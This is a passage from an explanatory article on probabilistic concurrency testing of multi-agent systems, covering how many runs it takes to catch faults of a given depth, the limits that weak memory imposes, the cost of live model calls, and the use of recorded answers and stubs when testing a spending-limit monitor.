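| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 in 8 | 35 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 | 44 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 46,000 |
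| 10 | 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 10 million | about 46 million |
| 10 | 50 | 2 | 1 in 500 | about 2,300 |

The last row shows the benefit of counting fewer steps. Burckhardt and colleagues count only operations that synchronise threads, such as taking a lock, instead of every instruction. For agents, the harness could count tool calls, database operations and the monitor's decisions, and ignore the agent's private steps between them.

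The company's test ran 46,000 times without a failure. If the test could trigger a fault of depth 2, those runs would have found it with at least 99% probability. The company still can't say that its system is 99% likely to be correct. A fault might have greater depth, or need a request that the test doesn't include.

The guarantee also assumes that every thread sees the latest value in memory. Gao (2022) points out in the master's thesis *Probabilistic Testing for Weak Memory Concurrency* that it doesn't extend to programs in which threads can see writes late or out of order. Monitors that read from delayed copies of a database have a similar problem. The harness has to treat the arrival of each update as a separate step, or it will never test a monitor whose copy is out of date.

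### When every run costs money

These numbers are manageable for a program that finishes in milliseconds, but not for agents that call a paid language model. If one run with ten agents costs $0.50 and takes a minute, 46,000 runs cost $23,000 and take 32 days if done one after another.

Live models also weaken the bound, which assumes that the inputs stay the same from run to run. If the model's answers make the fault possible in only one run out of five, the minimum chance per run falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000, and the company needs about 230,000 runs.

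Recording the model's answers and replaying them removes the cost and the variation, but answers recorded under one schedule may not apply under another. If B read a total of $0 in the recorded run and reads $60 in the new one, its recorded answer was to a different prompt. The harness can store each answer with the exact prompt that produced it and call the model only for new prompts.

A stub, a small program that stands in for the model, avoids the calls. It can request $60 every time, or generate random amounts from a fixed seed so that engineers can repeat a failure. At ten milliseconds a run, 46,000 runs take less than eight minutes. A stub is often the better choice for testing whether the monitor keeps the total within $100, because the monitor has to enforce that limit for any request, including ones the real model rarely makes.

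Stubs can't test a guarantee that depends on the model's behaviour. CoAgent relies on the model to repair its work after a notification, and TraceFix's runtime monitor doesn't check that agents follow the protocol's order. Testing either design requires real model calls, so a company could use stubs to find the dangerous schedules and run only those with the live model.

The stand-ins for other systems need the same care. CCF's test software at first used a crude imitation of how machines join and leave the network. After making the imitation and the specification more realistic, the team found through simulation that a departing machine could stop responding too early and leave the network permanently stuck. For payments, a stub bank that always answers immediately would never cause a timeout, so the tests would miss the software paying twice after one.
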